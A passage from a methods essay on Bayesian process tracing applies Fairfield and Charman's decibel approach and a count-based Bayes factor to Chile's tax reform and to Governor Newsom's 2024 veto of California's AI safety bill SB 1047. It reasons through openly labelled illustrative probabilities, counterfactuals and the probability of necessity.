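For example, an explanation fails the hoop test 2% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if the rival is true, so a failure favours the rival by 20 to 1.

Fairfield and Charman consider the four names unnecessary, because evidence confirms an explanation by degrees and these ratios already give the degree. The names can also mislead, because the same evidence can be a smoking gun against one rival explanation and useless against another. A technical adviser to the right told Fairfield that when he called abolition a mistake, the legislators replied that they would lose votes if they didn't approve it. Their reply is strong evidence against the institutional explanation, but it doesn't help to distinguish the equity-appeal explanation from the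 median-voter explanation, because legislators would fear losing votes under both.

### From tests to odds

The method rests on a rule of probability named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes. For two competing explanations, it takes this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times more probable the analyst thinks one explanation is than the other before looking at the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first explanation than under the second. The posterior odds are the odds the analyst should assign after looking at the evidence. With several pieces of evidence, the analyst multiplies their likelihood ratios to get the Bayes factor for the whole body of evidence.

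Fairfield and Charman express these ratios in decibels, the unit of loudness:

weight in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 2 is about 3 decibels, a ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, and a ratio of 1,000 is 30 decibels. Multiplying ratios corresponds to adding decibels, so an analyst can sum the weights. Fairfield and Charman also argue that people judge very small probabilities better on such a scale. They estimated how likely each piece of evidence was under the explanation that fitted it best, then judged how many decibels less likely it was under the others. For evidence that clearly separated two explanations, they used 30 decibels, roughly the difference in loudness between a quiet bedroom and a normal conversation.

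The table shows how strongly each of their six pieces of evidence favours the equity-appeal explanation over each rival, in decibels.

| Evidence | Against institutional | Against core-constituency | Against median-voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-left officials and congressional records: the right had repeatedly blocked abolition since 1990 | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Lagos and a finance ministry official: the challenge forced the right to agree | 10 | 10 | 10 |
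| A finance ministry official: talks with business about abolition had failed after 2001 | 26 | 30 | 26 |
| The right's technical adviser: its legislators feared losing votes | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| *El Mercurio*, a newspaper close to the right: Lavín's advisers saw the bill as a trap | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| A right-wing deputy: the coalition accepted the reform to protect its candidate | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Total | 156 | 133 | 115 |

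The right's earlier refusals are strong evidence against the institutional explanation. Chile's institutions hadn't changed between 1990 and 2005, so if they produced cooperation in 2005, they should have produced it before. The refusals are only weak evidence against the core-constituency explanation, since wealthy Chileans could have valued the benefit in the 1990s and lost interest later. The failed talks are better evidence against it, because business had refused to give up the benefit only a few years earlier, and its shareholdings are unlikely to have changed much in that time.

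The "trap" in the newspaper report was a labour bill that the government had sent to Congress during the 1999 campaign. Lavín's advisers thought he had narrowly lost that election because the right rejected the bill.

Readers start with different beliefs, so Fairfield and Charman ran the calculation for three kinds of reader. The first had no preference among the four explanations. The second thought the median-voter explanation very improbable, because earlier research had found that the Chilean right defended its wealthy supporters while winning poor voters. The third was a sceptic who thought the equity-appeal explanation about 100,000 times less probable than any of the others.

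| Reader | Prior: equity-appeal | Prior: institutional | Prior: core-constituency | Prior: median-voter | Posterior odds for equity-appeal over its closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 115 dB, about 330 billion to 1 |
| Doubts median-voter | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.001% | 133 dB, about 20 trillion to 1 |
| Sceptic | 0.0003% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 65 dB, about 3 million to 1 |

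All three readers end up almost certain of the equity-appeal explanation. Relative to the median-voter explanation, the sceptic starts at 50 decibels against it, and the evidence adds 115 decibels in its favour, so the sceptic ends at 65 decibels in favour.

The sceptic's beliefs can move in the wrong direction at first. If he hears the deputy and the technical adviser first, his belief in the median-voter explanation rises to 99%, because both men talked about votes and he still thinks the equity-appeal explanation absurd. He changes his mind only when he learns of the right's earlier refusals.

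### What a self-interested witness is worth

Lagos told Fairfield that the benefit "never would have been eliminated if I had not taken Lavín at his word". He was well placed to know, but he also had a motive to say this even if it was false, because it makes his government look clever and the right look as though it had to be forced to be fair.

Fairfield and Charman count the fact that Lagos made the statement as the evidence and leave open whether it was true. If the equity-appeal explanation is right, he had no reason to hide it, and they put the chance of hearing such statements from him and the finance ministry informant at 60%. If a rival explanation is right, both men were mistaken or lying. Fairfield and Charman allowed for the temptation to take credit, but Fairfield had found both informants knowledgeable and sincere, so they put the chance at 6%. The likelihood ratio is 60/6 =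 10, or 10 decibels.

For the reader with no preference, this evidence alone raises the probability of the equity-appeal explanation from 25% to 0.60 / (0.60 + 3 × 0.06), or about 77%. For the sceptic, it raises the probability from 0.0003% to 0.003%.

These figures depend on how likely the government was to tell this story if it were false. If that chance was 30% instead of 6%, the ratio falls to 2, or 3 decibels, and the reader with no preference reaches only 40%. If Lagos and his officials would have claimed the credit whatever had happened, the ratio is 1 and their statements provide no evidence, however much they knew.

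The right-wing deputy had the opposite motive. He said that his coalition had accepted something it would normally have refused "so as not to harm the presidential option". This was embarrassing for his party, so Fairfield and Charman put the probability that he would say it at only 5% even if it was true. But they thought he was about 1,000 times less likely to say it if it was false. His remark alone would raise the confidence of the reader with no preference from 25% to 99.7%. Another right-wing deputy said only that Lavín had agreed with the proposal and the right had therefore supported it. Deputies would probably have said that under any of the four explanations, so Fairfield and Charman gave it no weight.

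But an analyst can misjudge what is embarrassing. A deputy who had to justify the vote to wealthy supporters might have preferred to blame the campaign, whatever the real reason was. If he would have done so 0.5% of the time under the rival explanations, his remark provides 10 decibels of evidence, the same as Lagos's, instead of 30.

Witnesses who talk to each other shouldn't count as independent. Fairfield and Charman treated Lagos and the finance ministry official as one piece of evidence, because a president and his officials probably share an account of their own success. A presidential adviser told Fairfield much the same thing, and they gave his account almost no extra weight. If they had given each of the three men 10 decibels, the government's version would have totaled 30, as much as the deputy's admission.

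### Can the numbers be trusted?

Odds of 330 billion to 1 are not believable for any claim about why politicians voted as they did. Fairfield and Charman tested how much their conclusion depends on such extreme figures. When they cut most of the likelihood ratios by a factor of ten, the evidence against the median-voter explanation fell from 115 decibels to 68. Cutting them by a factor of fifty left about 40 decibels, which is still roughly 10,000 to 1. A reader who thinks they greatly exaggerated the evidence could therefore still accept their conclusion.

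Fairfield and Charman also repeated the exercise with the evidence in a different order, which shouldn't affect the result. On the first attempt, the probability of the whole body of evidence under some of the explanations changed by several orders of magnitude. They then adjusted their numbers in both versions until the results matched. Because their initial estimates differed so much, the exact total means very little. They accept that assigning such numbers involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness", and think the main benefits of the exercise are to train researchers' intuition and to show exactly where they disagree.

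The political scientist Andrew Bennett (2022) predicts in *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of their later book, that most researchers will apply the reasoning informally or work out the numbers for only one or a few pieces of evidence.

Sherry Zaks, also a political scientist, argued in 2021 that researchers using the method can easily inflate their confidence in the explanation they already favour, because they rate the strength of their own evidence. She also objected that the method needs mutually exclusive explanations, whereas in politics several causes often work together. Many hypotheses in the field amount to "this matters, too".

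Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) respond to the point about combined causes in *Understanding Bayesianism*. They argue that "this matters, too" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify whether the cause was major or minor, or whether it worked alone or through something else, so nobody can say how likely a piece of evidence would be if it were true. They recommend writing out each combination as a separate hypothesis. For rebellions, the hypotheses could be that greed is the main motive, that grievance is, that each independently adds to the chance of rebellion, or that greedy leaders succeed only where their followers have a grievance. Greed and grievance each appear in three of these, but only one of the four can be true.

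As Bennett points out, an analyst who has compared every hypothesis with one reference hypothesis has implicitly compared them all with each other. Each new hypothesis therefore adds only one comparison per piece of evidence.

Bennett and colleagues also criticized a formula that Zaks had proposed for combined hypotheses. Under her formula, if a clue has a 50% chance of being absent under each of two theories, it has a 25% chance of being absent when both are true. But if the first theory already includes the second, "both are true" means the same as "the first is true", and the chance has to stay at 50%.

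Bennett and colleagues have the better argument about combined causes. But their answer also shows a limit of the Chilean analysis, which assumed that exactly one of the four explanations was true. A fifth possible explanation is that Lagos's challenge succeeded only because so few shares still qualified for the benefit. If this were true, the deputy, the technical adviser, Lavín's advisers and Lagos would all have said much the same things. Business might well have refused to give up the benefit in private talks, when nobody was using an election to put pressure on it. The six pieces of evidence therefore do little to distinguish this explanation from Fairfield's, despite the enormous totals in the table.

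The challenge was necessary under both explanations, so the evidence still supports the claim that the right would have refused without it. But the evidence doesn't show that the same challenge would have worked in 1995, when many more shares qualified. A researcher who asks whether lobbying was necessary for a veto, as the next section does for California's SB 1047, can likewise leave some combinations of causes unresolved.

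Bennett and colleagues' advice about hypotheses doesn't solve the problem of inflated confidence, because researchers still choose the likelihood ratios themselves.

### Counting evidence instead of weighing it

*A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) uses an invented example to show how large this problem can be. A researcher wants to know why democracy broke down in a country. Her explanation is that elites helped an authoritarian leader to power, and the rival is that weak institutions failed to stop him. Of her 12 observations, 9 favour her explanation, including a secret memo describing the elites' plan, and 3 favour the rival.

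She decides that the memo is 50 times more likely under her explanation, and that each of the other observations favours one side by 5 to 1. The three observations against her cancel three of the ordinary ones in her favour, leaving five, so the Bayes factor is 5⁵ × 50, or 156,250. A colleague agrees about which side each observation favours, but thinks the ordinary ones do so by only 1.5 to 1 and the memo by 2 to 1. His Bayes factor is 1.5⁵ × 2, or about 15. If both start with even odds, she gives the rival explanation a probability of less than 1 in 100,000 and he gives it about 6%.

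López and colleagues therefore build a Bayes factor from the counts alone. They imagine a pool of all the observations that the researcher could have made, and write θ for the share of the pool that favours her explanation. They take her explanation to mean that θ is more than one half, and the rival to mean that it is one half or less. If each observation is an independent draw from the pool, the probability of finding exactly 9 favourable observations out of 12 is:

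220 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³

The 220 is the number of ways to choose 9 observations out of 12. Neither explanation gives an exact value for θ, so López and colleagues average this probability over the values that each allows. The average is 0.147 over all values above one half and 0.0071 over all values up to one half. Dividing the first by the second gives about 20.7, which they call the uniform-weights Bayes factor because every value in a range has equal weight.

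This average includes values of θ near zero, at which 9 out of 12 would be almost impossible, so a defender of the rival could object to it. López and colleagues therefore also calculate a worst-case Bayes factor, using the value of θ most favorable to the rival. That value is one half, which gives the counts a probability of 220/4,096, or 0.0537. Dividing 0.147 by 0.0537 gives a Bayes factor of about 2.7.

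Both results are easy to check with whole numbers. There are 7,814 ways to choose at most 9 items out of 13, and 378 ways to choose 10 or more. The uniform-weights Bayes factor is 7,814/378, or 20.67. The worst-case Bayes factor is 7,814/(13 × 220), or 2.73.

López and colleagues propose setting the rival aside only if the uniform-weights figure is at least 20 and the worst-case figure is above 1. With even prior odds, a Bayes factor of 20 leaves the rival with a probability just under 5%. A worst-case figure above 1 means the counts favour the researcher's explanation whatever values of θ the rival's defender thinks most likely. Nine favourable observations out of 12 narrowly pass both thresholds. If the evidence in the pool were evenly split, a researcher would still find 9 or more 7.3% of the time and wrongly set the rival aside.

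The count-based method gives much more cautious estimates than the decibel method. Five of the six pieces of Chilean evidence favour the equity-appeal explanation over the median-voter one, and the technical adviser's remark favours neither, so it isn't counted. Five out of five gives a Bayes factor of 63 with uniform weights and 10.5 in the worst case, compared with Fairfield and Charman's 330 billion. Even these figures may be too high, because Fairfield selected the six pieces as the key evidence for her argument rather than drawing them at random from everything she had found.

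The method is cautious because it ignores how strong each observation is, so a confession counts as much as a rumour. López and colleagues let researchers correct this by counting a strong observation several times. Counting the secret memo as 10 observations raises the two Bayes factors to 2,337 and 143. But choosing 10 is the same kind of personal judgement the method was meant to avoid.

### Independence and unbiased collection

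The result of 20.7 also depends on assumptions that evidence about politics rarely meets. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption fails. The recoding figure follows from the formula, and López and colleagues report the other figures.

| Change to the example of 9 out of 12 | Uniform-weights Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| None | 20.7 |
| One observation switches sides, leaving 8 out of 12 | 6.5 |
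| Every pair of observations has a correlation of 0.02 | 13.8 |
| Every pair has a correlation of 0.10 | 5.5 |
| Every pair has a correlation of 0.30 | 2.2 |
| The researcher expects mixed evidence whichever explanation is true | 7.4 |
| The researcher expects one-sided evidence whichever explanation is true | 28.1 |

Observations are correlated when, for example, several come from one interview or newspapers repeat each other. Even a correlation of 0.02 lowers the result below the threshold of 20. Correlation also makes lopsided counts more common. With an evenly split pool and a correlation of 0.30, a researcher would find 9 or more favourable observations 29% of the time, up from 7.3%.

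People can also disagree about which side an observation favours. López and colleagues applied their method to six published studies, using two AI agents to code the evidence. One agent gave each study's author the benefit of the doubt, and the other was sceptical. The researchers kept only the observations that both agents coded the same way. In a study of how a Catholic party emerged in nineteenth-century Prussia, the agents agreed on only 10 of 24 observations. In a study of a Norwegian welfare reform, the agreed counts were 7 to 4, which fails both thresholds. That study passes only if a letter in which policymakers explained their motive counts as several observations.

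Biased collection is an even bigger problem. If the researcher is 1% more likely to find any given observation that favours her explanation than one that favours the rival, 9 out of 12 no longer reaches 20. If she counts the memo as 10 observations, her conclusion holds until she is 2.3 times as likely to find favourable evidence as evidence for the rival.

López and colleagues worry mostly about a researcher who looks harder for evidence for the explanation she favours. Participants in a decision can also cause bias, because they often publish their arguments and keep their bargaining private. The count-based method assumes that most of the observations the researcher could have made favour the true explanation. When the bargaining is hidden, this assumption can fail even if she searches fairly.

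Suppose 60 documents are evidence that money explains a decision and 40 are evidence that argument does, but the first kind is only a third as easy to find. A researcher who finds 12 documents will have, on average, about 4 that support money and 8 that support argument. Her count favours the wrong explanation, and collecting more documents in the same way will make her more confident in it.

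## The veto of California's SB 1047

Much of the bargaining over SB 1047 was hidden because people lobbied Governor Newsom in private calls and meetings. Newsom did explain his veto in a public letter, members of Congress published their letters, and companies posted their objections online. The public record also gives dates for most of the steps that led to the veto.

### The bill's path to the governor

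State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to cover AI models that cost more than $100 million to train.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill |
| 21 May | The Senate passes it, 32–1, with seven senators not voting |
| 18 June | The Assembly's privacy committee approves it, 8–0 |
| 2 July | The Assembly's judiciary committee approves it, 9–1 |
| 15 August | Wiener amends the bill, and eight House Democrats ask Newsom to veto it |
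| 28 August | The Assembly passes it, 48–16 |
| 29 August | The Senate approves the amended version, 30–9 |
| 17 September | Newsom says he is undecided |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |

The committee votes come from LegiScan's *Votes*, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) confirms the first Senate vote. The official Assembly tally was 48–16, the figure in a legal note by Bustamante, but news reports gave different counts. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gave 41–9, and JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) gave 49–15. Assembly members can add or change votes after the roll call if the result stays the same, which probably explains the early 41–9 count.

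These were large majorities, but the Assembly's fell short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto, which is 54 of the Assembly's 80 members. Between May and August, opposition in the Senate also grew from one vote to nine, and at least two senators who had voted yes didn't do so again. The industry's campaign may have caused this shift. But prominent members of Congress had also come out against the bill by August, and senators may simply have been paying more attention.

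A Senate committee analysis from that spring, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), listed 41 supporting organisations and nine opponents, all nine of them business associations. The individual companies and investors who later led the opposition weren't on the list.

Wiener made the August amendments in response to industry advice, according to Bustamante. He dropped a proposed regulatory agency, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of perjury charges for developers who made false certifications. He also narrowed the ban on releasing dangerous models, so that it applied to an unreasonable risk that a model "will" cause critical harm rather than that it "can". But the changes didn't all favour the industry, because he also moved the start of compulsory outside audits from 2028 to 2026. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported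 that Anthropic concluded the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it still found parts of the bill "concerning or ambiguous".

The evidence that the industry shaped the amendments is therefore stronger than the evidence that it caused the veto. But shaping the amendments doesn't necessarily take political money, since a company can send a senator advice without hiring a lobbyist.

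### Who campaigned, and what they spent

OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in spring 2024, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers’ AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. On 19 June, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, in which Midha (2024) objected that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models. The firm also set up a website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead. Meta held events in San Francisco to rally startups against the bill, according to the San Francisco Chronicle (2024).

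The hire most relevant to the governor is the least well documented. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a commentary by a supporter of the bill, states that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom, as a lobbyist. A dated lobbying registration would be better evidence. If the firm hired Kinney after 29 August, when only Newsom's decision remained, it was probably paying for access to the governor. If it hired him a year earlier, it may have done so for other business.

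The amounts spent on lobbying are weak evidence of what influenced the veto. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on California lobbying from January to June, on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). The two companies therefore reported spending at most that much against the bill while it was going through the Senate. Google's spending then rose to the $10.7 million discussed earlier, which LAist noted was 41 times its average for the two previous quarters, but the fight over payments to news publishers explains much of that rise. Google's total was also only about 6% of the nearly $168 million that all lobbyists' clients spent in California that quarter, by CalMatters' count.

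Opposition also came from people the industry wasn't paying to lobby. Representative Zoe Lofgren and seven other California House Democrats told Newsom in their letter of 15 August that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" and neglected demonstrable risks such as deepfakes. They added that developers can't control everything users do with open-source software. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) reports that Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, also opposed the bill because of its effect on open-source developers, though it wanted some AI regulation. Neither Mozilla nor the group of House Democrats was fully independent. Mozilla's president counted his own organisation among those the bill would have shut out, and Transformer describes Google as a major donor to Lofgren and two of the other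 signatories.

### What Newsom said and signed

Newsom liked technology companies long before SB 1047. His 2013 book *Citizenville* criticised governments for adopting technology too slowly. The Los Angeles Times traces his interest in politics partly to his annoyance at a city rule that made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop. In 2023 and 2024, he vetoed bills that would have required human operators in large self-driving trucks.

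Newsom also had close ties to the industry. Google's founders attended his wedding, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, is godfather to his eldest child. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against being recalled. The donors may have been buying goodwill, or supporting a politician who already agreed with them.

But Newsom sometimes went against these companies. In 2022 he signed a children's privacy law that the trade association NetChoice then sued to block. In 2024 he signed SB 976, which limits addictive social media feeds for minors, over the objections of NetChoice and of Chamber of Progress, a group whose members include Meta, Google and Apple. He also signed 17 bills on generative AI in the 30 days before the veto, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives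 to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), although the announcement lists 18. Most dealt with specific uses, such as election deepfakes, digital copies of dead performers and insurers' decisions about treatment.

On 17 September, Newsom discussed SB 1047 on stage with Benioff at a Salesforce conference. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill* (2024). He worried about the effect on open-source developers, but he was still weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and had not decided what to do. Days before the veto, he told the Los Angeles Times that with such a bill "it depends on who the last person on the call was". He could also have let the bill become law without his signature, as Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) explains.

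In his veto message, Newsom first objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He didn't mention open-source software or developers' liability, two objections the industry had pressed hard.

### Eight pieces of evidence

In this calculation, the four explanations are mutually exclusive, so the spending explanation includes the possibility that the money paid for the argument that persuaded Newsom. Under the other three, he would have vetoed the bill even without the spending.

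The probabilities in the table are the author's own, chosen for illustration. Each is the chance of finding that piece of evidence if the explanation at the top of its column is true.

| Evidence | Spending | Argument | Expert | Prior views | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The bill passed by large margins despite industry opposition | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Straw in the wind, against spending |
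| 2. Newsom had long favoured light regulation of technology | 60% | 60% | 60% | 90% | Hoop test for prior views, passed |
| 3. He signed other technology bills, some over industry opposition | 40% | 60% | 60% | 50% | Straw in the wind, against spending |
| 4. He said he was undecided less than two weeks before the veto | 50% | 60% | 40% | 20% | Weak hoop test for prior views, failed |
| 5. In September he repeated opponents' arguments | 60% | 70% | 40% | 30% | Straw in the wind, for argument |
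| 6. He complained that the bill covered only the largest models | 20% | 20% | 25% | 25% | Straw in the wind |
| 7. Companies ran a paid campaign and reportedly hired his confidant | 95% | 70% | 70% | 70% | Hoop test for spending, passed |
| 8. Nothing in the record above directly links money to the decision | 90% | 99% | 99% | 99% | Smoking-gun test for spending, failed |

The large margins show that the industry's campaign failed in the legislature, which is strong evidence against the claim that money controlled legislators' final votes. They are weak evidence about Newsom, because the industry needed to persuade only him. The bills he signed are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a company could accept a rule on deepfakes and still fight hard against liability for its largest models.

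Newsom's record fits the prior-views explanation, but his professed indecision doesn't. If his existing views had decided the veto, he should have known his answer by mid-September. He may have been pretending to be undecided, to keep both sides hopeful or to seem fair, so the table still lists a 20% chance of such remarks under that explanation.

Newsom's September remarks closely resemble what opponents had already said. In their letter a month earlier, the House Democrats had contrasted hypothetical risks with demonstrable ones. They also wrote that methods for managing AI risk were "still in their infancy", and Newsom's veto message called AI itself "a technology still in its infancy". The phrase is common, so he may not have taken it from the letter. He could have first heard the objection about liability from the companies' paid campaign, since Midha published it in June. But the House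 Democrats made nearly the same point, so he could have heard it without that campaign.

Newsom's complaint that the bill covered only the largest models is the most disputed of his stated reasons. Taken literally, it is an argument for regulating more companies, which the industry hardly wanted. Some supporters of the bill, including Zvi in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found this reasoning perverse, and a reader who agrees may conclude that it was a pretext. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, whose main duties also fall on large developers, so he can't have had a fixed objection to limited coverage. But he could have meant the objection in 2024 and later changed his mind, or cared more about how heavy the duties were.

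The last item is the lack of direct evidence linking money to the veto, such as a memo or an aide's account of a donor's threat. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, said that its failure "demonstrates the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". She inferred the cause from the outcome and didn't describe anything she had witnessed. The table's assumed probability that direct evidence would have become public if money had decided the veto is 10%.

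### The result, and how far it moves

Multiplying down each column, and starting all four explanations at 25%, gives these results.

| | Spending | Argument | Expert | Prior views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the eight probabilities | 0.0062 | 0.0126 | 0.0060 | 0.0028 |
| Final probability | 22% | 46% | 22% | 10% |

The evidence lowers the probability of the spending explanation only from 25% to 22%. The public record on SB 1047 is very weak compared with the evidence on Chile, where Fairfield and Charman had testimony from inside both coalitions. The figure for the expert explanation is also provisional, because the table leaves out the specialists Newsom consulted.

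The next table varies the two most disputed items. The rows vary the probability of the complaint about large models under each explanation. A reader who thinks the complaint was sincere might choose 10% under the spending explanation and 30% under the others, while one who thinks it was a pretext might reverse those figures. The columns vary how often direct evidence would have become public if money had decided the veto.

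| Probability of the spending explanation | Public half the time | Public 10% of the time | Public 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complaint was sincere | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| The original estimate | 14% | 22% | 24% |
| The complaint was a pretext | 34% | 49% | 51% |

The conclusion that Newsom would probably have vetoed the bill anyway holds in eight of the nine cells, though barely in one of them. In the ninth, the odds are close to even. A reader's starting belief matters at least as much. Someone who starts out 50% confident in the spending explanation ends at 46% with the original estimates and between 15% and 76% with the variations. Someone who starts at 10% ends at 9% with the original estimates and at most 26% with the variations.

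The ranking of the other three explanations is even less secure. Items 4 and 5 both rely mostly on what Newsom said in the same two weeks, so they aren't fully independent. Leaving out item 5 cuts the argument explanation from 46% to 34%, but the spending explanation falls only to 20%. A log of Newsom's calls between 17 and 29 September, or the drafts of his veto message, could easily outweigh all the evidence in the table.

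### Rules for imagining the veto without the money

The spending explanation is a claim about what Newsom would have decided without the industry's money. James Fearon argued in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) that anyone who names a cause for a single event relies on a counterfactual of this kind, usually without saying so. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin's *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996) and Jack Levy's *Counterfactuals and Case Studies* (2008) set out rules for telling a careful counterfactual from a guess.

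An analyst should first specify exactly what the counterfactual changes, and change as little of history as possible. Removing only the lobbying payments of July to September 2024 leaves Newsom's career as it was, whereas without every donation he ever received from Silicon Valley, he might have held different views or a different office. Fearon also recommends choosing a cause close to the outcome, because each additional step between them is another chance to be wrong.

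The change also has to be consistent with everything the analyst holds fixed. Companies that expected SB 1047 to cost them a great deal wouldn't have stayed out of the fight without a reason, so the analyst has to supply one. A law against paid lobbying on pending bills would have stopped both the companies and the bill's sponsors, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, from lobbying. An agreement among the companies not to spend would have left the sponsors free to campaign alone. Newsom seems more likely to have signed the bill under the agreement than under the law, although the industry would have spent nothing in either case.

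To be testable, the claim that Newsom would have signed the bill without the money has to specify how the money changed his decision. One testable version is that Andreessen Horowitz's lobbyist reached Newsom in late September, that Newsom was still wavering, and that nobody else would have made the same case to him as effectively. Each step could be false, but the last is the most doubtful, since Newsom could have heard the case from Lofgren or from the technology executives he already knew. The mechanism should also be consistent with other research. The experiments on legislators make it more plausible that money bought a meeting with Newsom than that it paid for a research paper that changed his mind.

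Finally, the analyst has to follow the consequences of the change, including those that complicate the argument. Wiener softened the bill after hearing from the industry. Without any industry lobbying, the version that reached Newsom might still have included the perjury penalty and the new agency, and he might have been more likely to veto it. Levy also warns that later events can reverse the effects of a change. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the companies might have persuaded the legislature to repeal or weaken it before most of it took effect.

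A counterfactual should also have implications for other cases, a criterion Tetlock and Belkin call projectability. If Newsom vetoes technology bills only when companies pay for a campaign against them, he should sign similar bills that nobody pays to fight. Researchers could check that against his other decisions.

### What removing the money removes

People who disagree about the veto are often imagining different changes. One person might imagine removing only the hired lobbyists, another removing all the spending but letting executives keep writing letters and making calls, and a third removing the companies' opposition altogether. The table assumes a veto was 80% likely as things were, and its other probabilities are invented.

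| Change to history | What stays | Chance of a veto | Probability that the missing factor was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hired lobbyists | Advertising, executives' own calls, other opponents | 75% | 6% |
| No political money | Executives' own calls, other opponents | 60% | 25% |
| No opposition from companies or investors | House Democrats, Mozilla, some researchers, Newsom's own doubts | 40% | 50% |

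The spending explanation concerns only the second row. Two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the industry killed SB 1047, because the one who says it did may be thinking of the third row and the one who denies it may be thinking of the first.

The counterfactual also depends on whose money is removed. Andreessen Horowitz ran the most conspicuous campaign, but Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a supporter's account, describes the firm as only one of several major players and perhaps not the most politically influential. Removing its spending alone might therefore have changed very little.

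### The probability that a cause was necessary

The last column of the table uses the same calculation that gave 18% in the invented example near the start. As a formula, it is:

probability of necessity = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the probability of a veto with the campaign and p₀ is the probability without it. If p₁ is 80% and p₀ is 60%, then across 100 situations that look exactly like September 2024 to an outside observer but differ in Newsom's private thoughts, he vetoes the bill in 80 with the campaign and in 60 without it. If the campaign never prevents a veto, he would have vetoed the bill anyway in 60 of those 80 situations. The campaign was therefore necessary in the other 20, which is 25% of the 80.

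The formula depends on two assumptions. The first is no confounding, meaning that the two probabilities differ only because of the campaign. An analyst can violate this assumption by taking p₁ from bills that companies fought and p₀ from bills that they ignored. Suppose governors veto 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. The formula would give (80 − 20) / 80, or 75%. But companies may have fought bills that governors already disliked because they expected to win. If governors would have vetoed 60% of those bills without the campaigns, the correct answer is still 25%.

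The second assumption is that the campaign never turns a veto into a signature. This is doubtful for SB 1047 because of the August amendments. Suppose lobbying made the bill mild enough for Newsom to sign in 10 of the 60 situations where he would have vetoed it without the campaign. Then 50 of the 80 vetoes with the campaign would have happened anyway, and the campaign was necessary for the other 30, or 37.5%. The campaign could have turned at most 20 vetoes into signatures given these numbers, in which case it was necessary for 40 of the 80 vetoes, or 50%. Without the second assumption, an analyst can say only that the probability of necessity is between 25% and 50%.

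This range and the 22% from the evidence table are estimates of the same quantity. Both rely on invented inputs, so their closeness doesn't confirm either one.

### When several causes were each enough

When several causes may each have been enough to produce an outcome (overdetermination), a low probability that any one of them was necessary is hard to interpret. Suppose that the industry's campaign, the House Democrats' letter and Newsom's own doubts each independently had a 50% chance of being enough for a veto, and that Newsom vetoes the bill if at least one is enough. The chance of a veto is then 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Without the money it is 1 − 0.5², or 75%, so the money was necessary with probability 12.5 / 87.5, or about 14%. The same is true of the other two. In the remaining 57% of vetoes, at least two pressures were enough and no single one was necessary. If each pressure had an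 80% chance of being enough, the probability that any given one was necessary would fall to about 3%, even though all three would be stronger.

A low probability of necessity can therefore mean that the money had little influence, or that it had a strong influence but so did other causes. To tell these apart, an analyst can consider removing several causes at once. Suppose Newsom would have signed the bill if both the money and the House Democrats' letter had been absent, but would still have vetoed it if only one had been. The two were then substitutes. Banning the spending alone wouldn't have saved the bill, but the money still protected the opponents in case the letter failed.

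The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure for such cases in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They count the smallest number of other factors, k, that would have to change for a cause to become necessary, and give that cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1). A cause that was already necessary gets 1. If the money would have been necessary without the letter, it gets 1/2. If it would have been necessary only without both the letter and Newsom's doubts, it gets 1/3. The measure gives a backup cause some responsibility, but it doesn't give the probability that a ban on spending would have changed the outcome.

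Sometimes only one of two sufficient causes produces the outcome. If Lofgren's letter had convinced Newsom in August, a lobbyist who would otherwise have convinced him in September would have had no effect. A counterfactual can't show which one caused the veto, because Newsom would still have vetoed the bill if only one had been missing. Process tracing can, if it establishes when he made up his mind.

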